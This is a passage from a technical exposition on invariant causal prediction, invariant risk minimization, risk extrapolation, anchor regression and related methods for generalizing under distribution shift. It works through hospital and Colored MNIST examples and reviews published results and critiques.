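These are equal only at g = 1, the true causal slope, whereas ordinary regression in the original hospital gives 3/2. Data from the second hospital provide the causal information missing from the first hospital's records. The test assumes that age has the same distribution in both hospitals. It is much harder with many features, because regression no longer finds the right coefficients for each subset. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) lists later methods that also allow hidden causes but place other restrictions on the model.

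### Curved relationships

The linear tests can go wrong when the true relationships are curved. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, construct a case in which X₁ causes Y and both cause X₂:

Y := X₁ + X₁²/2 + V

X₂ := Y − X₁ + X₁²/2 + W

where V and W have the same variance and the environments differ only in X₁. A straight line in X₁ alone fits differently in each environment, because it misses the curve. But X₂ works out as X₁² + V + W, so the linear prediction X₁ + X₂/2 has the curve built in, and its error is (V − W)/2 in every environment. The set {X₁, X₂} is the only one to pass the linear test, and the procedure names X₂, an effect, as a cause.

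The remedy is to test whether the outcome is independent of the environment given the subset, without assuming linearity. In the example, {X₁} then also passes, and the intersection is correct. However, no such test can be valid for all distributions and still detect dependence, so every practical version assumes that the relationship is simple in some way. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six approaches in simulations. One reliable approach was to fit a flexible model to the pooled data and compare the distribution of its errors between environments.

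In those simulations, the outputs rarely included false causes, but they also rarely included all the true ones. Each output's score was the number of features it shared with the true set of parents, divided by the number of features in either set. The average score was at most about a third for a target with one parent and about a tenth for a target with three. For one target, increasing the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 made recovery worse, because the tests began to detect small errors in their own fitted curves and rejected the true parents.

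That problem also threatens the guarantee, which assumes that the test wrongly rejects the parents no more than 5% of the time. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* measured this rate at 49% and 100% for two natural designs of a flexible test. The design it adopted has a lower rate, though still above 5%. Wrong rejections don't always produce a false cause, since the procedure may return nothing, but they make the stated confidence level hard to rely on.

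Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied the method to national fertility rates, with continents as environments and nine possible causes, such as income, education spending and child mortality. Of the three subsets that survived, one contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained infant mortality along with various economic measures. The two mortality rates are so closely related that either can replace the other, so neither appeared in all three subsets and the intersection was empty.

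This empty result is still informative, because every surviving subset contains at least one of the two mortality rates, so with high confidence at least one of them is a cause. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call such a group a defining set. They also used the surviving models for prediction, leaving out one continent at a time and predicting how fertility changed in its countries between 1973 and 2008. The prediction intervals were designed to contain the true change at least 80% of the time, and they contained it for 88% of countries. Intervals from a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, contained it for only 61% when the forest used all nine features. The causal intervals were typically much wider, because each one covers the predictions of every surviving model. Their higher coverage means they reflected the uncertainty better, but it doesn't show that the predictions were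 accurate.

### Choosing the most predictive invariant set

A method that returns only what all the invariant sets share will often return too little. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, look instead for the invariant set that predicts best. Their method picks the coefficients β that minimise

Σₑ Eₑ[(Y − βX)²] + γ Σⱼ Σₑ (Eₑ[(Y − βX)Xⱼ])²

where e runs over the environments and j over the features with non-zero coefficients. The left-hand term is the ordinary squared error. The right-hand term is a penalty, and γ sets its weight. It is zero when the prediction error is uncorrelated with every feature in use, in every environment. This happens exactly when the same coefficients are the best linear ones for those features everywhere. Features with a coefficient of zero add nothing to the penalty.

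For the two hospitals where invariant causal prediction failed, the original one and the one with the noisier assay, the penalty is zero if the predictor uses no features or only the load. Using the load reduces the error from 2 to 1, so the penalty-based method selects it. Any predictor that uses the marker incurs a penalty, because the marker's best coefficient differs between the hospitals.

The table shows what each method selects in the four-feature example with unlimited data and a large γ, if the constant term counts as a feature. It also gives the risk in the new environment, where X₁, X₂ and X₃ have risen by t.

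| What differs in training | Invariant causal prediction | Environment invariant least squares |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | X₁; risk 2 + t² | all four features; risk 1/3 + t²/9 |
| X₃ only | nothing; risk 3 + 4t² | X₁, X₂, X₄; risk 1/2 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₃, by equal amounts | X₁, X₂; risk 1 | X₁, X₂, X₄; risk 1/2 |

Least squares with the penalty does better in every row for moderate t, and it finds the stable blanket as soon as the training data include a shift in X₃. Without such a shift, it keeps X₃ because X₃ has been stable so far, and a later shift can make its predictions worse. The mistakes of invariant causal prediction come instead from leaving out causes that never shifted.

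Fan and colleagues wanted to recover the parents and their coefficients exactly, which requires a stronger condition. A feature is spurious here if, averaged over the environments, it is correlated with the noise in the outcome's equation. The condition is that the best linear coefficients for any set containing a spurious feature differ between at least two environments. If this holds and γ is large enough, the true coefficients are the only minimiser. With enough data, the method then keeps every parent and drops every spurious feature with high probability. Two environments can be enough. The condition always fails in the table, because X₄ is spurious and never shifts. This failure does not harm prediction as long as X₄ continues not to shift.

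The condition is close to the weakest possible for any method that uses only linear information. Fan and colleagues show this with a version of the patient example in which severity has variance 1 and the marker is X₂ := sY + W. The slope of severity on the marker is s/(s² + 1). If the assay has s = 2 in the first hospital and s = 1/2 in the second, the slope is 2/5 in both, so the marker looks as stable as the load. Invariant causal prediction could still distinguish the marker from the load, because it also compares the variance of the errors, which is 0.2 in the first hospital and 0.8 in the second.

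How large γ must be depends on how much the environments differ. In the same example, as long as the product of the two values of s is not close to 1, the threshold is proportional to

((s₁ + s₂)/(s₁ − s₂))²

This is 9 for assays with s = 0.5 and s = 0.25, but 361 for s = 0.5 and s = 0.45. A larger γ requires more data, so hospitals that are nearly alike help little even when the condition holds.

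### Weighing the subsets

Wu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a probability for each subset. They start with a prior probability p(z) for every subset z and update it with the data D:

p(z | D) ∝ p(z) × ∏ g(y | z) / pₑ(y | z)

The product runs over all patients, where pₑ is the distribution of the outcome given the features in z, fitted to the patient's hospital, and g is the same distribution fitted to all hospitals together. If the subset is invariant, the pooled fit is as good as the separate ones and the ratio stays near 1. If not, the pooled fit is worse and the ratio shrinks as patients are added.

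The empty set can be tested on 100 patients from the original hospital and 100 from the one with more variable loads. Severity has a variance of 2 at the first and 5 at the second, so a single normal distribution fitted to both has a variance of 3.5. The data are typically about 25,000 times less probable under this distribution than under two separate ones, which practically rules out the empty set.

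Wu and colleagues prove that the probability concentrates on the true invariant set as data accumulate, and does so faster when the environments differ more. The proof assumes that only one set is invariant. When the four-feature training data differ only in X₁, eight sets are invariant, the ratio is near 1 for all of them, and the prior determines which is most probable. The Bayesian version therefore makes better use of weak evidence, but it can't tell invariant sets apart when the environments provide no evidence to distinguish them.

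Computing the exact probabilities still means going through every subset, so for larger problems Wu and colleagues use an approximation that estimates one probability per feature. It ran on the yeast data with all 6,169 candidate genes, without narrowing them down first, and was more accurate than the earlier methods they compared it with.

### The cost of the search

An analyst can easily check whether a given subset of features is invariant by running a regression in each environment. Finding an invariant subset is harder because the analyst can't build one up a feature at a time. If X₁ and X₂ both shift in training, neither is invariant alone, but the pair is. Adding X₃ breaks the invariance if X₃ has also shifted. With 40 features, there are more than a trillion subsets to try.

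Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that a fast method for finding stable features is unlikely to exist in general. They consider the simplest form of the problem, with two environments, linear predictors and unlimited data, so the covariances among the features and between the features and the outcome are known exactly in each environment. The task is to decide whether any set of features has the same best linear coefficients in both environments, excluding the trivial case where all coefficients are zero.

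Finding a non-trivial invariant predictor is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Gu and colleagues prove this using 3-SAT, a well-known NP-hard problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", each involving three variables, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Gu and colleagues show how to convert any such list, in polynomial time, into covariances for two environments, so that a non-trivial invariant predictor exists exactly when the conditions can be satisfied. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding invariant predictors could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

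The conversion also preserves the number of solutions, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many invariant sets. The problem remains hard even when the identification condition of Fan and colleagues holds and the data determine the answer. Settling for approximately correct coefficients doesn't help either. Gu and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, the estimates of any polynomial-time method can improve arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate. In ordinary regression with many irrelevant features, by contrast, fast methods predict well under mild conditions.

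All this assumes that P ≠ NP, which is still an open conjecture. It does not require the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger claim that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

A hardness theorem concerns the worst case, so particular problems may be easier. With a dozen features, a computer can try every subset. With more, analysts can limit the size of the subsets or pick out promising features first, as in the yeast experiment, though this second approach risks discarding a parent. Fan and colleagues describe an approximation that makes gradient descent usable and test it with 70 features, but it is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Gu and colleagues give up exact invariance and propose a regularised estimator that is fast under extra conditions.

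The other obstacle is the choice of environments, and more computing power would not remove it. Kostin and colleagues observe that the available training environments typically do not determine the invariant set, and give this as one reason ordinary training often does better on realistic benchmarks.

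## Can a neural network learn an invariant representation?

The methods so far choose from a list of measured features, such as the load and the marker, but a photograph comes with no such list. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of its training pictures show cows on green pasture and camels in the desert, so the network can succeed by classifying the landscape, and it then fails on a cow at the beach. It should ignore the background, but it can't do this by ignoring particular pixels, because a pixel that shows grass in one picture may show an ear in the next. The causal relationships are between the things photographed, and the pixels only record the result. Text has a similar problem, since a word can carry the meaning of one passage and merely reflect the writer's habits in another.

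Mixing just two features can make subset selection fail. Suppose the hospitals' database stores the sum A = X₁ + X₂ and the difference B = X₁ − X₂ instead of the load and the marker. The slope of severity on A is 1/2 in the original hospital and 1/3 in the one with the noisier assay, and the slope on B changes from −1/2 to −1/5. Using both A and B is equivalent to using the load and the marker, which is not invariant either, and the empty set fails once loads become more variable. So no subset is invariant across the three hospitals, even though (A + B)/2 is the load. The search has to cover functions of the recorded features as well as subsets of them.

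### One classifier for every environment

A neural network can be split into a part that turns the input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a final step that turns those numbers into a prediction. Call the two parts Φ and w. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation on which one and the same final step is optimal in every training environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

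subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) for the given Φ, in every training environment e

Here w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. The problem has two levels, because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own.

If Φ extracts the load, the best final step in all three hospitals is to leave the number unchanged. If Φ extracts the marker, the best final step multiplies it by 2/3, 5/6 or 1/3 depending on the hospital, so no single w satisfies the constraints. A representation that gives every patient the same number also satisfies the constraints, but its risk is higher than the load's, so IRM selects the load.

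With squared error, the constraints require each value of the representation to have the same average outcome in every environment where that value occurs. Invariant causal prediction is stricter because it compares whole distributions. If one hospital's care is less consistent, so that V has a variance of 4 there, invariant causal prediction rejects the load but IRM can keep it.

### From the principle to a penalty

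Solving this problem directly would mean finding the best final step in every environment for each candidate representation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. They assume that the final step is linear. Any scaling can then move from w into Φ, so they fix w at the number 1 and let Φ be the whole predictor. IRMv1 minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (d/dw Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

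The derivative measures whether multiplying all predictions in an environment by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the risk there. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

With squared error, the derivative is 2Eₑ[(Φ(X) − Y)Φ(X)]. For the marker-based predictor 2X₂/3, it is 0 in the original hospital and 8/3 in the hospital with the noisier assay, where halving every prediction would reduce the error. When the load is the predictor, the derivative is 0 in both hospitals. The load and the constant 0 are the only linear predictors with no penalty in these two hospitals, so IRMv1 with a large λ selects the load. Invariant causal prediction returned nothing from the same data.

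The drawback of this simplification is that the penalty imposes only one condition per environment, however many features there are. Fan and colleagues' penalty requires the error to be uncorrelated with each feature in use, whereas IRMv1 only requires it to be uncorrelated with the prediction. A predictor whose predictions are too high for some patients and too low for others can meet this condition if the errors balance. Arjovsky and colleagues knew that a linear test might fail to exclude non-invariant predictors. They expected the risk term to exclude them in general, but left open whether there were exceptions.

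"Invariant Risk Minimization" proves a guarantee for linear models with mixed features. If there are d recorded features and the representation keeps r independent combinations of them, about d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments ensure that invariance in training carries over to all other environments. For 100 features and ten combinations, that is about 100 environments. Fewer can be enough in practice. In simulations with 20 features and three environments, IRMv1 recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction.

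### Penalising differences in risk

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare the risks themselves. Suppose a predictor has a risk of 0.5 in one hospital and 0.7 in another. If a third hospital differs from the first in the same way but twice as much, a straight-line guess puts its risk at 2 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.9. Minimising such extrapolated risks favours predictors whose risks are close together. A simpler variant, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks across the m training environments:

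Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f))

According to *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), Krueger and colleagues preferred this form because it gives a smoother function to optimise.

The risk of a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ differs by 3b² between the original hospital and the one with the noisier assay. The two risks are equal only if b, the marker's weight, is zero, so V-REx also learns to predict from the load alone.

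V-REx goes wrong when hospitals differ in how predictable their patients are. Suppose a second hospital has the same assay as the original but less consistent care, so that V has a variance of 4. Predicting from the load then has a risk of 1 in the original hospital and 4 in the second, and V-REx penalises the difference. The risks of aX₁ + bX₂ differ by 3(1 − b)², so a strong penalty forces b to 1. The best predictor with b = 1 is the marker alone, which has a risk of 1 in both hospitals. V-REx therefore uses the marker, an effect of the outcome, and drops the load, its cause, while IRMv1 still selects the load. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise in the data. They see its advantage in problems where the distribution of the features also shifts, because when a model is too simple to fit every input well, the penalty puts more weight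 on the kinds of input it fits badly.

Neither penalty has any effect if the predictor from ordinary pooled training is already optimal, with equal risk, in every training environment. Suppose the sources in the four-feature example differ only in X₁. The full-feature predictor (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3 is best in every source, with a risk of 1/3 in each, so it has the lowest pooled risk and both penalties are zero. IRM and V-REx therefore return the same predictor as ordinary pooled training for any λ, and are just as vulnerable to a later shift in X₃.

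### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped the label with 25% probability. They coloured each image red or green according to its final label, but swapped the colour for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The digit corresponds to the load, the label to severity and the colour to the marker.

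A model that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time on the two training sets and 10% of the time on the test set. A model that identifies every digit correctly and ignores colour is right 75% of the time on all three sets. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
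| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by about 50. The greyscale model did better still, so it is worth removing an unreliable feature by hand when someone can identify it.

The 25% label noise matters because without it the digit would determine the label, and a predictor that made no errors in training could also make none in testing. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that in many image tasks the image does determine the label, because people produce the labels by looking at the images. On that view the image causes the label, and ERM has a good chance of success. Schölkopf and colleagues instead treat digit recognition as anticausal, because they take the label to be the digit the writer intended.

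The comparison also favoured IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the original experiment chose IRM's settings by accuracy in the test environment but chose ERM's arbitrarily. They reran the task with squared error and 100 random choices of settings for each method. IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM in the test environment. But when they chose the settings by performance in the training environments, as a real user would have to, the resulting predictor did worse in the test environment than always predicting 0, which is halfway between the two labels.

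### A predictor that fools the penalty

Kamath and colleagues also found a version of the problem in which IRMv1 selects the wrong predictor even with unlimited data. They reduced each image to two numbers, X₁ for the digit and X₂ for the colour. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ is Y with its sign flipped with probability α, and X₂ is Y with its sign flipped with probability β. Only β varies between environments. If a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, then the averages of X₁Y, X₂Y and X₁X₂ are a, b and ab respectively.

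For a predictor f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment when the average of f² equals the average of fY:

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b

This must hold in both training environments, which have different values of b. Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by the difference in b leaves

2w₁w₂a = w₂

One possibility is that w₂ = 0. The first equation then gives w₁ = a, which is the invariant predictor, or w₁ = 0. But if w₂ is not zero, w₁ must be 1/(2a), and putting this into the first equation gives

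w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²))

These extra solutions exist when a² is greater than 1/2, which means label noise below about 14.6% or above 85.4%. The original Colored MNIST has 25% noise, so it has no extra solutions. With 10% noise, a is 0.8, and 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂ passes the test although it uses colour. Since the solution does not depend on b, this predictor has zero penalty at every value of β, and adding more environments of the same kind cannot rule it out.

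The table gives the risks when the training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 and colour is reversed in the test.

| Predictor | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | Test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant: 0.8X₁ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| ERM: 0.692X₁ + 0.246X₂ | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| IRMv1, large λ: 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂ | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Kamath and colleagues report half these values because they halve the squared error. Their test figure for ERM is also slightly lower than the value calculated from its weights. IRMv1 selects the predictor in the last row over the invariant one because both have zero penalty and the former has lower training risk. As λ increases from 0, the solution moves from the ERM predictor towards the one in the last row and relies increasingly on colour.

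In the environment with β = 0.2, the predictor gives 0.956 when X₁ and X₂ are both 1, slightly above the true average of 0.946. When X₁ is 1 and X₂ is −1, it gives 0.294, below the true average of 0.385. The small error in the common case balances the larger error in the rarer one, so rescaling all the predictions together would not help, and the predictor passes. A flexible final step could correct each value separately, but it would need different corrections at β = 0.25, where the true averages are 0.929 and 0.5. The two-level objective therefore rules out this predictor, and the failure comes entirely from the simplification. V-REx also avoids the failure, since 0.8X₁ has the lowest risk of all predictors whose risks are equal in the two environments.

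When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these noise levels, IRMv1 lost the advantage it had over ERM in the original task. The two did about equally well in the test, although the calculation suggests that IRMv1 would do worse.

The two-level objective can fail as well. In another of their examples, each of two features predicts the outcome with the same slope in every environment, but a predictor that uses both is not invariant. The first feature has the same spread in every environment, while the second feature's spread varies. If the second feature varies widely in training, it gives the lower risk, so IRM selects it. In a new environment where that feature is almost always zero, the predictor is barely better than a constant, while the first feature would have predicted as well as it did in training.

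With finite samples, estimated relationships never match exactly across environments. Kamath and colleagues imitated this sampling error by changing the label noise in three environments from 25% to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and making similarly small changes to the colours. The only predictor that then satisfied IRMv1's condition exactly was the one that always returns 0. The penalty weight λ therefore has to be large enough to discourage the use of colour but not so large that it rules out every other predictor, and they knew of no principled way to choose it.

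### More shortcuts than environments

A real photograph has many unreliable features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with two kinds of hidden features. Some have the same relationship with the label in every environment. The others, called environmental features, have averages that depend on both the label and the environment. The network receives only a mixture of the two kinds.

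Suppose two environmental features each have a noise variance of 1. Among sick patients they average 3 and 1 in one hospital, and 1 and 3 in another. Among healthy patients the averages have the opposite signs. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 for the sick and −4 for the healthy in both hospitals. A representation that includes the sum meets IRM's constraints exactly and lowers the training risk, so IRM uses it. In a third hospital, where the features average −3 and −1 among the sick, their sum averages −4, the same as for healthy patients in the first two hospitals. If the third hospital had been in the training data, no combination of the two features would have met the constraints.

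Each new environment removes one such combination. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the mixing is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features, barring exact coincidences. With fewer environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features may satisfy IRM's constraints and have a lower error than the invariant predictor. This condition is hard to meet for images, which may have thousands of environmental features, because few data sets have that many environments.

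When the mixing is nonlinear, having more environments than features may still not be enough to learn an invariant representation. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that places a large ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment. Inside the balls it uses only invariant features, and outside them it behaves like ERM. With 1,000 environmental features, balls with a radius of about 39 standard deviations leave out fewer than one training example in ten trillion, so the penalty is practically zero. A new environment far enough from the old ones lies almost entirely outside the balls. If the environmental features there also point strongly enough to the wrong label, the predictor is wrong in more than about 97% of cases.

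This theorem shows that the IRMv1 objective cannot distinguish a good predictor from a very bad one. It does not show that training a network would produce the bad one. The construction is contrived, and networks often learn something simpler. Still, the theorem removes the guarantee that was the reason to prefer IRM to ERM. The same arguments apply to V-REx and similar penalties.

### Repairs

Large networks create a further problem for the penalty, because they can fit their training data almost perfectly. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if the total training risk is at most δ, the IRMv1 penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the slope of the risk can change. Risk can't be negative, so a risk close to zero can't be falling steeply. A network that has fitted the training data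 by relying on colour therefore incurs almost no penalty, however badly it would perform in other environments.

Their repair squares the derivative for each example before averaging and extrapolates these penalties across environments, as Krueger and colleagues do with risks. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing IRM variants on synthetic data and four image data sets. But the new penalty is no longer zero for an invariant predictor. For the load, it is 4 in the original hospital and 16 in the one with more variable loads, although the mechanism for severity is the same in both. Weighting this penalty heavily would shrink the predictions towards zero.

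In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) use a second set of parameters to adjust λ, the penalty's weight, during training. These parameters are trained to make the penalty as large as possible, while the network is trained to minimise the total loss. This did better than an earlier method with a fixed weight in most of their experiments. The method adds no information about shifts beyond what the training environments contain.

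A penalty can also remove useful invariant features, a problem that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call "over-invariance" in *DivIL*. They trained small networks with IRMv1 and V-REx on synthetic data with eight invariant and eight unreliable features. To see what the networks had learned, they set all but a few features to zero and measured the size of the resulting representation. Some invariant features produced a much weaker response than others.

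The synthetic test is weak evidence that this does harm. Every invariant feature averaged 10 for one label and −10 for the other, and the noise in two of them had a standard deviation of only 0.1. Either of those two identifies the label almost without error, so a network can ignore the rest while losing almost no accuracy. Stronger evidence is that a remedy helped on 12 data sets of text, images and graphs. It adds a task that trains the network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same input, which encourages it to keep more detail. However, that task might also improve a network for other reasons.

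### Three kinds of shortcut in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether IRMv1 works better against some kinds of shortcut than others. They used about 100,000 book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful, 127,600 news articles in four categories, and 87,533 film descriptions labelled thriller or romance. In each data set they created three kinds of shortcut:

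- The label determines which extra word the researchers insert into the text. The word matches the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- A hidden factor influences both the label and an inserted feature. The feature misrepresents that factor 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- The researchers insert nothing, but select texts so that an existing feature agrees with the label in 70% or 90% of them.

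The test environment reversed each shortcut completely. IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM there in all nine combinations of data set and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On new texts from the training environments, it was less accurate than ERM in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

These data sets are much larger than the two-number example, but the learning problem is still simple. A pretrained language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers, and the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of it. IRMv1 therefore reweighted an existing representation instead of learning a new one. Each experiment also contained one deliberate shortcut whose strength differed between the two environments. That may be why two environments were enough, since Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem requires more environments than unreliable features. Completely reversing the shortcut is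 also the most favourable test for IRM. If the shortcut only became a little weaker, the loss of accuracy could outweigh the gain.

Grunenwald and colleagues then tested shortcuts that are harder to separate from the task, such as the association between gender and profession in short biographies. IRMv1 reduced reliance on these too. With actors' names, which carry real meaning, the result depended on tuning λ carefully.

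## Is there a middle course between using everything and using only causes?

The causal predictor's guarantee covers shifts of any size, but real shifts have limits. A new reagent might add 2 or 3 to every marker reading, but it won't add 1,000. In the earlier example, each training hospital's reagent adds its own constant to the marker. If these constants have variance 1, pooled least squares predicts severity as (2X₁ + X₂)/3, where X₁ is the load and X₂ the marker. In a new hospital whose reagent adds c, this predictor has a risk of 5/9 + c²/9. Predicting from the load alone has a risk of 1, which is lower only if c is above 2 or below −2. An analyst who expects c to be near 2 has reason to give the marker less weight than least squares does, but no reason to drop it.

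### Instrumental variables

The best-known method for choosing such an intermediate weight, anchor regression, builds on a technique that economists use when a common cause is hidden. An instrumental variable, or instrument, changes a feature, has no connection with the hidden causes, and affects the outcome only through that feature. For example, suppose that a hospital buys catheters from two suppliers, that one kind carries more bacteria, and that chance decides which kind a patient gets. Let Z be 1 for the dirtier kind and −1 for the cleaner one, and let H be the patient's age, which nobody recorded:

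X := Z + H + U

Y := X + 2H + V

Here X is the load, Y is the severity, and H, U and V are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The equations come from an abstract example in *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018).

Least squares gives a slope of 5/3, because a high load suggests an old patient. But the two groups of patients have the same average age and differ by 2 in both average load and average severity. Only the load can explain the difference in severity, so the causal slope is 2/2 = 1. With several features and instruments, the usual method is two-stage least squares, which predicts the features from the instruments and then regresses the outcome on those predictions.

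The causal slope has a risk of 5 however much the loads shift, while least squares has a risk of only 3.67 in the training data. Good instruments are also scarce. If the environments serve as instruments, they must outnumber the features, and the environments must not affect the outcome directly.

### Penalising the errors that an anchor explains

Anchor regression needs less than an instrument. An anchor is a variable that records a source of differences in the training data, such as the hospital or the year, and that none of the other variables influences. It may affect the outcome and the hidden causes directly. The method picks the coefficients β that minimise

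E[(Y − βX)²] + (γ − 1) E[(P(Y − βX))²]

where P(Y − βX) is the part of the error that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the hospital, this part is each hospital's average error. At γ = 1 the penalty disappears and the method is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the solution approaches that of instrumental-variables regression. If several sets of coefficients solve the instrumental-variables problem, it approaches the one with the lowest training risk.

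In the catheter example, a predictor bX makes the error

(1 − b)Z + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)U + V

The anchor Z explains only the first term, so the objective is

γ(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1

and the best slope is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). This is 5/3 at γ = 1 and 9/7 at γ = 5, and it approaches the causal slope of 1 as γ increases.

Suppose that in a new hospital every patient's load shifts by the same amount t. Replacing Z with t in the error shows that the risk there is the objective above with t² in place of γ. Minimising the objective therefore minimises the largest risk over all shifts of up to √γ in either direction. At t = 1.8, the risk is 5 for the causal slope, 4.66 for least squares, and 4.28 for anchor regression with γ = 5.

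Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the same equality holds in general. The objective equals the worst-case risk over all environments that add a vector v to the variables, provided that

v vᵀ ⪯ γ M E[Z Zᵀ] Mᵀ

The matrix M shows how strongly each anchor shifts each variable, including the outcome and the hidden variables. The sign ⪯ means that the squared shift of any combination of variables is no larger on the left than on the right. With γ = 5, the method guards against squared shifts up to five times the training average, or shifts about 2.2 times as large. The theorem assumes that all equations are linear and keep their coefficients, that the anchor acts by adding to the variables, and that the noise is independent of the anchor and has the same distribution in the new environment.

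The theorem does not require the anchor to be a valid instrument, and when it isn't, a larger γ can move the predictor away from the causal one. Suppose some hospitals have older patients, so Z acts on age instead of load, with H := Z + noise and X := H + U. The best slope is then (4 + 3γ)/(2 + γ), which rises from 2.33 at γ = 1 towards 3. In a hospital where the average age is higher by t, the causal slope has a risk of 5 + 4t², compared with 3.22 + 0.44t² for least squares and 4.02 + 0.08t² for anchor regression with γ = 5. The causal slope is the worst of the three at every t because a high load now helps predict age, which drives severity. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same ranking in their own example with a shifting hidden cause.

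For the hospitals whose reagents differ, anchor regression with the hospital as anchor gives

((1 + γ)X₁ + X₂)/(2 + γ)

This is what pooled least squares would have given if the reagents' constants had varied γ times as much. The table gives the risks in a new hospital whose reagent adds c.

| Predictor | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 4.56 |
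| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.49 |
| Load only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anchor regression is the best of the three when c is between about 1.5 and 3.5. Below that range it protects against shift more than it should, and above that range it protects too little.

A large γ extends protection only in directions in which the training environments already differ. If the environments in the four-feature example differ only in X₁, anchor regression returns the full-feature predictor at every γ, just as IRM and V-REx do at every λ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call coefficients that stay the same at every γ "anchor stable". They prove that such coefficients are causal effects under several conditions, including that each feature has an anchor acting directly on it. That condition fails here because no anchor acts directly on X₂, X₃ or X₄.

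They tested the method by predicting 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington from four weather measurements. The anchor was the day, and the test data came from a period outside the training data. The 90th percentile of the daily error was lowest with a γ of about 2, which made it about 10% lower than with least squares. The 5th percentile was lowest with a γ of about 0.35. The penalty therefore reduced the error on days with large errors and slightly increased it on days with small ones, as the theory suggests.

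### Differences in spread

Anchor regression uses only differences in averages. The original hospital and the one with the noisier assay have the same averages, so the penalty is zero for every predictor and changing γ has no effect. *Causality-oriented robustness* proposes a method called DRIG, short for "distributional robustness via invariant gradients", which compares the risks instead:

R₀(β) + γ Σₑ ωₑ (Rₑ(β) − R₀(β))

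R₀ is the risk in the reference environment, which is the one with the least noise, and the weights ωₑ sum to 1. DRIG is least squares on the reference environment alone at γ = 0 and on the pooled data at γ = 1. It is the same method as anchor regression if the environments differ only in their averages and the anchor is zero in the reference environment.

For the two hospitals with different assays and equal weights, DRIG gives the marker a weight of 1/(2 + 1.5γ), which is 0.29 at γ = 1 and 0.11 at γ = 5. A weight of 0.11 is best for an assay whose noise has variance 8.5, about twice the highest variance in training. Anchor regression leaves the weight at 0.29.

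DRIG's robustness theorem resembles anchor regression's, but it covers changes in variance as well as in averages. It assumes linear equations with fixed coefficients and a reference environment whose noise is the smallest in every direction. As with anchor regression, environments may act on the outcome and on hidden variables.

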